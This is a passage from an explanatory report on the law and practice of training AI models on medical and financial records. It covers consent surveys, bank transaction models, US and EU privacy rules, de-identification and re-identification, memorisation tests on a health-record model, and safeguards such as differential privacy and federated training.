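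Surveys suggest that people want to be asked before their data is used to train AI. In an Australian consumer survey that CHOICE cites, 83% said companies should need their approval to train AI on their personal data. The question wasn't specifically about medical records, and people might answer differently about a cancer model than about an advertising tool. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) discusses a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 72% of US adults considered it extremely or very important that doctors tell them when they use AI in their care. Only 16% thought their doctors had ever done so, although 81% of physicians in another survey said they used AI in their practices. These figures concern treatment, not training, but patients who don't know that software is taking notes can hardly object to what the software's maker does with those notes.

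People's answers also depend on who benefits. In a 2016 British survey for the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, 61% would rather let companies use health data for research than miss out on the benefits, while 17% opposed company access under any circumstances. Enrico Coiera, an Australian professor of medical informatics, told CHOICE that he would agree to non-commercial research on his de-identified data, but thinks nobody should build AI with patients' records without their consent.

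His distinction is hard to apply, because a hospital often needs a company to turn a research model into a product that doctors can use. Banning commercial involvement would deny patients some good tools. A hospital could instead negotiate a return, such as free use of the product or a share of the income, and publish the terms. I-MED's patients provided the material for a product sold in dozens of countries, and nobody told them. Control over the model matters too. One expert whom the Science Media Centre quoted on Foresight warned that rich health data are "incredibly hard to anonymise", and wanted such models to remain under strict NHS control.

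The evidence on selective consent is a good reason not to require signed consent from every patient, at least for publicly overseen research that will benefit patients like them. Patients should still be told how their records will be used. Including a notice in the app or letter that confirms an appointment costs little, and patients who ignore it stay in the data. The few who object will introduce some bias, but Britain's experience in 2021 suggests that more people object when they first hear about a project from someone else.

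## Who may authorise training on financial records

A bank that wants to train a model on its customers' payments seldom has to ask anyone outside the bank. It usually relies on the contract a customer accepted when opening the account, a privacy notice that lets the customer opt out of some sharing, or rules that allow the use of data to prevent fraud. Banking has no general equivalent of medicine's long tradition of research consent and ethics review, which leads a hospital's lawyers to expect to need a review board's approval or a legal exception.

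### How a payment becomes training data

The Brazilian digital bank Nubank has described its method in detail. Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025), in *Your Spending Needs Attention*, present nuFormer, a model that predicts which customers will fall behind on their payments. In its basic form, one record consists of an amount, a date and a short description. Suppose a customer pays 43.20 to "Corner Pharmacy" on Tuesday 3 March. The software turns this into a short sequence of tokens:

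1. One token shows that money left the account.
2. One of 21 tokens gives the range that the amount falls into.
3. Three tokens give the month, the day and the weekday.
4. The remaining tokens spell out the description in pieces of words.

An average transaction takes 14 tokens in the compact format, compared with about 55 as full text. The model can process up to 2,048 tokens at a time, which is roughly 146 payments instead of 37. The compact format drops the exact amount and the year but keeps a pharmacy's name, and ordinary purchases can reveal an illness.

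The model first learns to predict the next token in customers' histories, as a language model does with text. Nubank then fine-tunes it on records of who later missed payments and combines it with 291 other variables, such as credit bureau scores. Nubank uses the resulting model to make credit decisions for over 100 million people.

| Model | Training data | Reported gain | What the company discloses about permission |
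|---|---|---|---|
| nuFormer (Nubank) | About 500 billion tokens of transactions | 1.25% better at ranking likely defaulters above other customers | Nothing |
| PRAGMA (Revolut) | 24 billion events from 26 million user records | Catches 65% more fraud than Revolut's earlier model | Mentions privacy rules, but no legal ground |
| Payments Foundation Model (Stripe) | Tens of billions of transactions | Catches 64% more card-testing attacks on large businesses | Nothing |

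Braithwaite and colleagues say Nubank's gain, though it looks small, is three times what a successful new model usually brings. More data did not always help. In one experiment, predictions improved when the researchers left out one of three sources of transactions, because its records had displaced more useful ones from the model's limited input. A bank therefore can't assume that it needs every record it holds, which matters under the GDPR's necessity test.

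*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Revolut, a digital bank based in London, trained on customers' payments, trading and activity in the app, as well as the messages the bank exchanged with them. With small adjustments, the same pretrained model can detect fraud, score credit applications and predict which products a customer will take up. This saves work, but one training run then serves purposes that may need different permissions.

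The paper calls the customer histories "pseudonymised" in one sentence and "fully anonymised" soon after. The GDPR covers pseudonymised records but not anonymous ones. Removing names from thousands of dated events rarely makes a customer's history anonymous, so Revolut probably needed a legal basis for the training.

Stripe processes payments for online shops, where criminals test stolen cards by making many small purchases. In 2025, Stripe announced a model that it said increased detection of these attacks by 64%. WhiteSight's *Stripe's fraud detection and prevention system is secretly its best salesman* reports that detection rose from 59% to 97% of attacks on the largest businesses, which accounts for the 64% figure. Stripe's announcement does not give the rate of false alarms, which matters to customers whose genuine payments the software blocks.

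Many of the people in Stripe's data have no account with it and may not know that it handled their payment. The same is true of Visa, since a cardholder's contract is with a bank. Visa trained its TREASURE model on six billion card transactions, according to *CADENCE* (2026). The model uses up to 512 of a cardholder's earlier transactions to predict where they will shop next and how much they will spend. For most cardholders, 512 transactions cover more than two years (*TREASURE*, 2025).

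### Notice and opt-out in the United States

The main US law on banks' customer data is the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. It requires financial institutions to send customers a privacy notice and let them opt out before sharing their non-public personal information with outside companies. If a customer does nothing, the bank may share the data. The Act puts few limits on what the recipient does with it, so a technology company could train its own model on the records of everyone who ignored the notice. California is stricter and generally requires the customer's written consent.

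A bank may share customers' records without letting them opt out if it does so to process a payment, prevent fraud or report to a credit bureau. It may also share them with a company it hires, or with another financial institution to market products jointly, if a contract restricts how the other company uses the data. A company that receives records under the fraud exception may use them only for that purpose, so a vendor that builds a fraud model for a bank can't use the same records to train a shopping recommender for its other clients.

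These limits mostly apply to data that leave the bank. The Act does not require a bank to have a particular purpose for using its own customers' records, and does not give customers a right to opt out of internal training. It also excludes information that does not identify a consumer, such as totals or records without names, addresses and account numbers.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) is stricter because it lists what people may do with credit bureau files. A lender can obtain a report to decide on a loan or review an existing account. An insurer can obtain one to price a policy, and an employer can obtain one to assess an applicant who has agreed in writing. Ordinary marketing is not on the list, although lenders and insurers can use the files to select people for firm offers of credit or insurance. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the credit bureau Trans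 Union from selling lists of consumers for targeted marketing.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) doesn't list training an AI model as a permitted purpose. A bank that trains a credit model on credit bureau reports has to connect the training to a purpose that is listed, or argue that de-identified files fall outside the Act. But the FCRA generally does not treat a bank's records of its own dealings with a customer as a credit report, so it mostly doesn't cover the card payments used to train a fraud model. It would cover bureau scores like those Nubank added if an American bank used them.

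### Section 1033 and linked accounts

The strictest American limits on reusing financial records are in a rule that nobody currently enforces. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, gives consumers a right to electronic data about their accounts. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued the rule under this section, which would require banks to share these data with any qualifying app the customer authorises.

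Under the CFPB's 1033 rule, an app could collect, use and keep only the data it reasonably needed for the service the customer had asked for. A budgeting app could not sell the data or use them for targeted advertising or to promote other products, and it would have to renew the customer's authorisation every year. It could still use the data to prevent fraud and improve the service. Training a better budgeting model would probably count as improvement, but training a general chatbot probably would not. Financial technology companies asked for changes to the ban on secondary uses, according to American Banker's *The CFPB plans to kill the 1033 rule. Open banking lives on*.

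Banks challenged the rule in court, and the CFPB's new leadership decided to rewrite it. The first banks were due to comply by 1 April 2026, but a federal court has barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule while the agency reconsiders it (Cozen O'Connor, *Section 1033 Compliance Date*, 2026). In August the CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review without making its contents public (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review*, 2026). PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* reports that the agency was considering letting banks charge for access. Experts expect either banks or fintechs to sue, depending on the fees (Berry, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, 2026).

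According to Lehtmets, ChatGPT users can already connect accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks. Claude and Gemini offer similar features in the US. A customer who links an account to ask about her spending has agreed to that use. But without the 2024 rule, the developer's terms and general consumer protection law largely determine whether it may also train on her transactions.

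### Account access in the EU

The GDPR covers what a bank does with records internally as well as what it shares. A bank can process a payment because its contract with the customer requires it, and it can screen for money laundering because the law requires it. For a fraud model, it usually relies on legitimate interest, and the GDPR's preamble gives fraud prevention as an example. The bank still has to pass the three-step test. To reuse the records for something else, it needs consent, a law that allows the reuse, or a purpose compatible with the original one.

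The preamble also says that direct marketing may be a legitimate interest, but customers have an absolute right to object to it. If they object, the bank must stop using their data for marketing, including any profiling for it, and can't refuse by claiming that its own interest is stronger.

Since 2018 the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) has required banks to give authorised companies access to payment accounts if the customer agrees. The directive allows a company that displays a customer's accounts in one app to use the data only for that service, so the company can't train an advertising model on it. The records also describe people who never agreed to anything, such as a friend the customer pays rent to every month.

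Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the Council and Parliament provisionally agreed in November 2025 on new payment rules to replace PSD2. A separate 2023 proposal, the Financial Data Access Regulation (FIDA), would extend access to savings, investments, insurance and some pensions, again with the customer's permission.

FIDA now seems unlikely to become law. In April, the European Commission's *Commission Non-paper on options for finalising trilogue negotiations* (2026), an unofficial paper for governments, noted that nothing had happened in Parliament since June 2025. Governments also disagreed about whether to exclude the largest technology platforms completely. According to Nolan's *AI's Back Door to Finance* (2026), the Commission now plans to withdraw the proposal.

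Nolan argues that withdrawing FIDA would help large American companies, which can negotiate access with each bank, more than small European ones, which depend on a legal right to it. Perplexity and Plaid launched AI financial analysis in 17 European countries in November 2026, using the payment account access that PSD2 already guarantees. The German Banking Industry Committee's *EU Open Finance Plans* calls FIDA a considerable burden for the financial sector and asks for a thorough revision.

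### From a fraud model to a marketing model

Suppose a bank trains a fraud model on its customers' card payments. The bank then realises that the same data could show which customers are about to buy a car or have a baby, so it trains a marketing model, first for its own offers and then to sell to retailers. Some of the data come from accounts that customers hold at other banks and have linked to the bank's app.

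| Law | Fraud model for the bank's own use | Marketing model for the bank's own use | Selling the marketing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the model reveals no customer's information |
| FCRA | Allowed with the bank's own records | Allowed with the bank's own records, but generally not with bureau files | The same |
| Section 1033 rule, for linked accounts (not enforced) | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
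| GDPR | Allowed if it passes the three-step test | Needs a compatible purpose or consent, and customers can object | The same, and harder to justify |
| PSD2, for linked accounts | Only as far as the account service or fraud rules allow | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The bank faces a problem under the GDPR as soon as it decides to train the marketing model. Customers expect their bank to look for stolen cards, but probably not to infer from their pharmacy purchases that they are pregnant. Article 9 also covers that inference, so the bank would probably need explicit consent. A bank that trains one general model for both fraud detection and marketing, as Revolut does, would have to consider marketing before the first training run.

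Under Gramm-Leach-Bliley, the bank may do everything before the sale without asking anyone. If it sells only the model's parameters, and nobody can extract customer records from them, it has arguably disclosed no personal information. If it sells a list of named customers with a score for each, it must first give those customers notice and a chance to opt out. The FCRA may also apply if buyers use the scores to decide who gets a loan, a job or insurance.

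American banks already do something similar without selling the data. In 2024 JPMorgan Chase launched an advertising business that lets brands target offers to the bank's customers based on their past spending. The bank selects the customers itself, so the brands do not need the records, and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act's opt-out for sharing data with outside companies does not apply.

### Why medical records get more protection

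US law treats medical and financial records differently mainly in whether it controls their use inside the organisation. Under HIPAA, a hospital generally needs each patient's authorisation to use their records to market another company's product, or to sell identifiable records. Under Gramm-Leach-Bliley, a bank can do such marketing without asking its customers, and can sell their records unless they opt out. Gramm-Leach-Bliley also has no counterpart to HIPAA's methods of de-identification, even though the shops and dates in card records can identify a cardholder without a name.

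The gap between financial and medical records is smaller in the EU because the GDPR covers both, although Article 9 adds protection mainly for medical records. Newer EU plans even give individuals more say over their financial records than over their medical ones. FIDA would require the customer's permission for each company's access, while the European Health Data Space will let a public body approve access to the records of every patient who has not opted out.

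American banks generally defend the present system. Their trade associations argue that Gramm-Leach-Bliley already protects customers, and that new privacy laws should exempt the data it covers. They have a strong argument on fraud, because if customers could remove their payments from a fraud model, criminals would do so first. Fraud is also rare, so a model needs many ordinary payments to learn what an unusual one looks like. Most customers benefit from fraud prevention, and few would want to sign a consent form for it.

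None of this justifies a marketing model, which works well without the customers who refuse. Consumer groups such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center have long argued that banks should have to ask customers before sharing their data, because few people read privacy notices and fewer act on them. By common estimates, about 5% of customers opted out after the first notices went out in 2001. In a November 2024 report, the CFPB warned that new state privacy laws exempt financial institutions or the data that federal financial privacy law covers, so people may have fewer rights over their bank records than over the data an online shop holds about them.

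This question rests on a dispute about whether financial data belong to the consumer or to the institution, which the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* connects with open banking. The model's purpose is a better guide than ownership, because a payment record describes a customer, a shop and sometimes a friend, and the bank produced it. A bank could train its fraud model on everyone's payments without asking, but ask in its app before using them for marketing. Asking would reduce its advertising revenue somewhat without weakening fraud protection for anyone's card.

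## De-identification, and what models reveal about records

Hospitals and banks often remove names from their records before training a model, and then treat the patients' or customers' consent as unnecessary. De-identification means removing or altering details so that nobody can reasonably tie a record to a person. Pseudonymisation replaces names and other identifiers with codes, which anyone with the key can reverse. In EU law, anonymous data do not relate to an identifiable person, so the GDPR does not apply to them.

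The same file can fit more than one of these terms. HIPAA lets a hospital keep a code that links each de-identified record to its patient, as long as the code is not derived from the patient's details and the hospital does not share the key. That file would count as de-identified under HIPAA but pseudonymised under European law, at least while the hospital holds it.

### HIPAA's two methods

Under the first method, safe harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These are names; places smaller than a state; dates other than years, and ages over 89; phone and fax numbers; email addresses; social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers; vehicle and device identifiers; web and IP addresses; fingerprints and other biometrics; full-face photographs; and any other unique number, characteristic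 or code. The hospital also must not actually know that someone could identify the patient from what is left.

Here is an invented discharge note:

> Ruth Keller, 52, of 14 Elm Street, Burlington, Vermont 05401 (record no. 448217) came in on 3 March 2026 after a fall from a horse. Dr Osei repaired a fractured pelvis. Ms Keller, a judge, has Addison's disease. She was discharged on 11 March. Her husband Tom's number is 802-555-0143.

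| Detail in the note | After safe harbor |
|---|---|
| Ruth Keller, Tom | Removed |
| Street, town and postcode | "Vermont 054", because more than 20,000 people live in that postal area |
| Record number, phone number | Removed |
| 3 March and 11 March 2026 | "2026", and a stay of eight days |
| Age 52 | Stays |
| Dr Osei | Stays, because the list does not cover doctors' names |
| Judge, riding accident, fractured pelvis, Addison's disease | Stays |

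Anyone who read in the local paper that a judge had been hurt while riding could recognise her in this record and learn that she has Addison's disease. The last item on the list would cover an occupation that only one person holds, such as governor of Vermont, but the state has many judges, so it does not cover hers. If the hospital knew about the newspaper report, it could not rely on safe harbor for this note. US government guidance interprets "actual knowledge" narrowly, so a general awareness that people can re-identify records does not count.

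The second method is expert determination. A person with statistical expertise analyses the data and documents why there is only a "very small" risk that the expected recipient could identify anyone, including by combining the records with other available information. The expert can keep exact dates, which matter to a model that predicts how an illness develops, and reduce the risk in another way, such as by grouping rare diagnoses. An expert would probably have noticed the judge. But HIPAA sets no numerical limit for "very small", and the organisation that wants to release the data usually pays the expert.

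### How a few facts single out a record

The best-known demonstration of re-identification came before HIPAA's privacy rule. In the 1990s a Massachusetts agency gave researchers the hospital records of state employees without names, but with each patient's date of birth, sex and postcode. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20 and looked for the state's governor, William Weld. Six people on the list had his date of birth. Three of them were men, and of those only Weld lived in his postcode, so she could pick out his hospital record.

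Sweeney later estimated that date of birth, sex and five-digit postcode were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Philippe Golle put the figure at 63% in 2006, using newer census data. The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones pointed out that Weld was an unusually easy target because newspapers had reported his collapse at a public event. He also pointed out that the voter list omitted many residents, so a unique match on it did not prove identity. Safe harbor now requires removing the full date of birth and postcode, which blocks this attack.

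Sweeney's work led to a measure called k-anonymity. Quasi-identifiers are details that an outsider might already know, such as age and sex. A table is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. Suppose a hospital publishes age bands, sex and postal areas, and Ruth Keller's record is one of eight for women aged 50 to 54 in area 054. If every other group is at least as large, the table is 8-anonymous. A neighbour who knows only her age and address cannot tell which record is hers. But if the table also gives the cause of injury, a neighbour who knows she had a riding accident may find that only one of the eight records matches.

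Even a large group does not always protect its members. If all eight women in a group have Addison's disease, a neighbour who knows that a woman is in the group learns her diagnosis without finding her record. k-anonymity also works badly for long histories, because almost any event could be a quasi-identifier, and changing hundreds of events to match other people's removes most of what a model could learn from the histories.

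In 2015, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people, with names and account numbers removed. For 90% of the people, knowing the shop and day of just four purchases was enough to single out their whole history. Knowing the rough price of each purchase made this easier. Critics replied that the researchers had not tested the stronger de-identification methods that statisticians use, and that a record can be unique in a dataset without having a name attached. Both points are fair, but a colleague who has been to lunch with someone four times already knows that person's name, and could often use those four purchases to find the rest of their payments. The models that Nubank and Revolut trained use much longer histories than the ones in this study.

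### EDPS v SRB

In the EU, the legal status of coded records depends on who holds them. The leading case followed the 2017 collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether it should compensate them. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, that the SRB had never told them it would share comments with Deloitte.

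According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the judges decided three points:

1. A person's opinion relates to that person, so the EDPS did not have to analyse the content or effects of each comment to establish this.
2. Pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in all cases. Pseudonymisation can prevent a recipient from identifying people, and for that recipient the data may then not be personal.
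3. The SRB still had to tell people about the transfer. That duty belongs to the relationship between the person and the organisation that collects the data, so what matters is whether the SRB could identify people when it collected their comments.

The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR. If a hospital sends coded scans to a start-up and keeps the key, the scans are still personal data for the hospital, which has to tell its patients who will receive them. The start-up may be outside the GDPR if it has no realistic way to identify the patients. The GDPR might apply to a company that also holds people's location histories, because the company could match those histories with appointment dates, as Matt Dinerstein said Google could do with the Chicago records.

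Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) welcomed the ruling as helpful for AI training. It does help developers who buy coded records, but if the data are not personal for the start-up, patients have no right to object to its training on their records and can only turn to the hospital.

Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. An organisation must consider whether anyone could isolate one person's record, link it with other data about that person, or infer something about them. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) describes two ways to do this. In the simplified approach, the organisation assumes that everyone can use any available technique. This approach is easy to apply but treats some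 anonymous data as personal. In the contextual approach, the organisation considers what the particular recipient is reasonably likely to do.

The contextual approach makes it easy for organisations to make assumptions that suit them, so the EDPB wants evidence for some of them. Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom* (2026) notes that organisations will have to provide more evidence if they rely on a legal ban on re-identification or on a recipient's supposed lack of interest in it. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026) adds that organisations should repeat the assessment periodically, because better AI may make re-identification easier. This is a real concern for free text, because language models could infer so much from ordinary Reddit comments.

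### The pseudonymisation clause

The proposed Digital Omnibus would write part of this case law into the GDPR. The European Commission also wanted to change the definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the member states rejected this, with support from the EDPB and the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

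In their October 2026 text, the member states instead added a clause on pseudonymisation, Article 25a. As Cornelißen explains, coded data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind them. If that party passed the data to someone who can, the transfer would again count as processing personal data. A company that processes records on a hospital's behalf would always stay under the GDPR. The EDPB would have to explain how to pseudonymise and anonymise data well in practice.

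The rule on sharing data is the main difference from the Commission's version, under which data would not have become personal for a company merely because a later recipient could identify someone. A June draft, the Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), applied the rule whenever nobody could rule out that the recipient had the means to identify people. That would be a strict standard for a start-up that sells coded scans to other developers.

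If the start-up publishes a model that can reproduce parts of the records, and a user could recognise a patient in them, publishing the model might count as passing on personal data.

### Experiments on health-record models

Experiments can test how likely a model is to reproduce patients' records. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV, the de-identified hospital records from Boston. The model processes each patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, medicines, procedures and laboratory tests, without doctors' notes, and predicts which codes come next. The researchers assumed that an adversary can enter prompts and see the results but can't access the model's parameters.

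They varied how much the adversary already knows about a patient, from nothing, to age alone, to the first 10, 20 or 50 codes in the record. For each prompt they generated many continuations. In the most important test, they looked for sensitive diagnoses in three groups: infectious disease, substance abuse and mental illness. They removed from the prompt any code directly related to the condition, and counted a prediction as positive if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations.

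The table gives the number of correct positive predictions, with the share of all positive predictions that were correct in brackets.

| What the adversary knows | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First 10 codes | 6 (35%) | 49 (47%) | 8 (89%) |
| First 20 codes | 8 (44%) | 41 (59%) | 11 (73%) |
| First 50 codes | 23 (41%) | 162 (58%) | 202 (72%) |

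Age alone revealed nothing. Given 50 of a patient's codes, the model was right in 72% of the cases in which it predicted mental illness, although only about 6% of the patients had such a diagnosis. It found only 11% of the patients who had one. An adversary who knows 50 codes already has a good part of someone's medical file, so the risk is greater from an insurer or a hospital employee than from a stranger.

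A model can correctly predict a patient's diagnosis without having memorized the patient's record. In one case, the model predicted HIV after a laboratory result showed a very low count of one type of immune cell, which the researchers regard as sound medical reasoning. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old who came to the emergency department with a history of falls. The researchers flagged this as suspicious because the prompt contained no clear sign of drinking. But heavy drinkers fall more often, so the model may have inferred the alcohol abuse from the falls.

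To test whether the model had memorised a patient or learned a general pattern, the researchers changed the patient's age and left the rest of the prompt alone. If the model had memorised one person, a small change in age should make the diagnosis disappear. In the two examples they describe in detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the model made the same prediction for people of similar ages, which suggests that it had learned a general pattern. The test is useful but could miss some memorisation, because age was the only personal detail the model used, and a model that had memorised a patient's unusual sequence of codes might make the same prediction even when the age changed.

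Other tests also found little. The researchers could not reliably tell whether a patient's record had been in the training data, even when they used 1,024 tokens of the record. When they compared whole generated histories with real ones, the closest matches consisted mostly of routine laboratory tests with normal results. They also prompted the model with diagnoses that occurred only once in the training data and found two worrying cases, sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, but those diagnoses are closely tied to the conditions the researchers were testing for.

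The results are reassuring, but they cover only one model trained on one hospital's coded data, and Tonekaboni and colleagues do not regard their tests as exhaustive.

Free text appears to be riskier than coded records, though the evidence is mixed. In 2021 Eric Lehman and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on clinical notes with invented patient names inserted. Using simple methods, they could not reliably recover which patient had which condition. In 2025 Anran Li and colleagues studied larger language models adapted to medicine, and also fine-tuned models on more than 13,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven health system. They found more memorisation than earlier researchers had reported for general text. Some of the memorised text was useful, such as accurate medical guidelines, and some was harmless boilerplate, but the models also reproduced sensitive clinical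 details. Results for coded records therefore don't show that a model trained on doctors' notes is safe.

Whether a model memorised a patient's record or inferred her condition matters less to her than to researchers. If her employer learns from the model that she probably has a mental illness, she could lose her job in either case. But the distinction determines which safeguard would help, since leaving her record out of the training data prevents memorisation but not inference.

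### What makes memorisation likelier

In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues inserted texts into a training corpus and showed that repetition and model size increase memorisation. Hospital notes are very repetitive because doctors often copy earlier text into new notes. Jackson Steinkamp and colleagues (2022) examined more than 100 million notes from one American health system and found that about half of the text duplicated earlier text about the same patient. Removing exact copies of whole notes would miss most of this duplication, since each new note usually adds a few lines.

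Tonekaboni and colleagues found that their model generated rare codes less often than they occurred in the data, so an unusual diagnosis is less likely to appear by chance. But when a model does reproduce one, an outsider can more easily link it to a person. Some theoretical work suggests that a model has to memorise unusual examples to handle them well, because it has nothing else to learn them from. The researchers recommend more caution with small groups, such as people over 85, who made up about 5% of the patients in MIMIC.

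Prompt length also matters, as the table shows. A developer who tests only with short, general questions will underestimate what someone with part of a patient's file could get from the model.

### Differential privacy

Tests can show only that the attacks someone tried did not work. Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee that also covers attacks nobody has thought of. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

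Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ, so epsilon (ε) measures how much one record can matter. If ε is 0.1, including a patient's record can make no result more than about 11% more likely. If ε is 1, the limit is a factor of 2.7, and if it is 10, the limit is a factor of about 22,000, which by itself guarantees very little privacy.

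To achieve this, the training software limits how far each example can shift the model's parameters and adds random noise to the combined adjustment. The noise hides the effect of a passage that occurs once, but the model can still learn a pattern shared by thousands of examples. Some useful patterns are also hidden, so accuracy falls.

Google measured that cost with VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model released in September 2025 and trained with differential privacy from the start. Its ε was at most 2, with a δ of about one in ten billion. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, VaultGemma scored about 11%, compared with 40% for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. On PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, it scored 68%, compared with 74%. Google described VaultGemma's overall performance as similar to that of ordinary models from about five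 years earlier. Google detected no memorisation when it prompted the model with the beginnings of training documents.

The large loss on trivia makes sense, because a model has to recall many facts that appear only a few times in its training data. A hospital might accept such a loss if it wants a model to learn common patterns of illness, but not if it wants help with rare diseases.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a patient's notes fill 40 such sequences, ε for the patient as a whole rises from 2 to 80, which makes the guarantee useless. A hospital should therefore treat everything about one patient as a single record, which requires more noise or more patients. Differential privacy does not stop a model from learning that smokers often get lung cancer and applying this to a smoker whose record was not in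 its training data.

### Enclaves, federated training and synthetic records

Other safeguards control who can see the records during training. One is a secure enclave, a protected computer system where the data stay while the model trains. It can be an environment like the one NHS England used for Foresight, or hardware that hides the data even from the company that owns the computers.

In federated training, the records never leave the hospitals. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changes in the parameters to a coordinator, which combines them and returns an improved model. Sarthak Pati and colleagues used this method in 2022 to train a model that outlines brain tumours on scans of 6,314 patients from 71 sites. Collecting those scans in one place would have required dozens of agreements to transfer patient data.

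Synthetic records describe artificial patients, which a generative model produces after training on real patients' records. A hospital can give the synthetic records to a developer and keep the originals.

| Safeguard | Risk it removes or reduces | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Researchers or cloud companies copying the records | The finished model may contain parts of them |
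| Federated training | Hospitals having to pool their records in one place | The parameter changes and the finished model can both reveal records |
| Synthetic records | Developers seeing the real records | The generator may copy real patients |
| Differential privacy | The model depending heavily on any one record | People with access to the training data can still leak them |

Synthetic records can reveal real people's data, a risk that is easy to overlook because no record is supposed to describe a real person. In 2025 Salman Dar and colleagues reported that image generators trained on CT, MRI and X-ray scans produced near-copies of real patients' scans in every dataset they studied. A hospital should compare synthetic data with the originals before publishing them, or train the generator with differential privacy.

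These methods work best together. Hospitals could use federated training to keep their records in place and add differential privacy to limit what the shared model retains. The methods can help a hospital show a review board or regulator that the risk is low, but they don't give it legal permission to train.

### When a model is anonymous

Safeguards like these can also help a developer in the EU show that a model is anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, the likelihood that anyone could obtain personal data about the people in the training data from the model must be insignificant. The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model designed to provide information about those people, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot qualify as anonymous.

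Developers have to document why they believe a model passes. A regulator can check which sources they chose, whether they removed or pseudonymised personal data before training, whether they used a method such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted current attacks. The tests should include attempts to reconstruct records and to find out whether someone's data were in the training set. Who can use the model also matters, because a hospital's internal tool that 20 doctors can query faces fewer attackers than a model anybody can download.

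The EDPB does not define "insignificant" as a number, and it does not accept that AI models are anonymous by nature. EHRMamba2's results would help its developer argue that the model is anonymous, since age alone revealed no sensitive diagnosis. The developer would still have to explain the suspicious predictions and repeat the tests for small groups of patients. Evidence like that from Yale would make it hard to defend the same claim for a model fine-tuned on doctors' notes.

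### Whether de-identification makes consent unnecessary

Supporters of training on de-identified records without consent argue that consent protects people from harm and embarrassment, and that a record can't harm or embarrass anyone if nobody can connect it with them. Asking for consent would then only add cost and bias the data, because the patients who agree differ from the rest. US law and the Australian regulator's decision on I-MED largely follow this reasoning.

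The argument is strongest for simple data under strict control. If a hospital counts how many patients of each age had pneumonia and trains a small model on the totals, a patient has little to worry about. The argument is much weaker for long histories and free text. Safe harbor left the judge recognisable, and four purchases were enough to single out most cardholders. An organisation that relies on de-identification instead of consent should therefore have to show that it works for the particular data, recipient and model, and check again when any of them changes.

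Even perfect de-identification does not resolve objections to how data is used. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona gave blood to university researchers for what they understood to be diabetes research. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins, and the work on origins conflicted with the tribe's own account of where it came from. The university settled the resulting lawsuits in 2010 for $700,000. Removing the donors' names would not have resolved their complaint, because the findings concerned the whole tribe. A patient may similarly object to a company using her records to build a commercial product, even if the company does not know who she is.

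Such objections seem a good reason to let patients opt out before a hospital sells their scans to a start-up. The hospital has to offer that choice before it removes the names, because once it has destroyed the key linking names to records, it can no longer find the records of a patient who changes her mind.

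## How the record of a source is kept and lost

When a hospital destroys the key that links names to records, it also loses the link between each scan and the consent form the patient signed. Anyone who later asks whether the patients agreed to AI training has to rely on what the hospital wrote down about the data. Longpre and colleagues list what a good provenance record should contain. The table adapts their list to an invented photograph of a child's skin condition.

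| Entry | For the photograph |
|---|---|
| Origin | The dermatology clinic of a named hospital |
| Date | Taken in May 2019, published in 2020 |
| Creator | The hospital's photographer |
| Data subject | A child, whom the hospital can identify from a code |
| Permission and its limits | The parents agreed to one journal article, but not to AI training |
| Transformations | Cropped, eyes masked, converted to JPEG |
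| Authors of the record | Who made each entry, and when |

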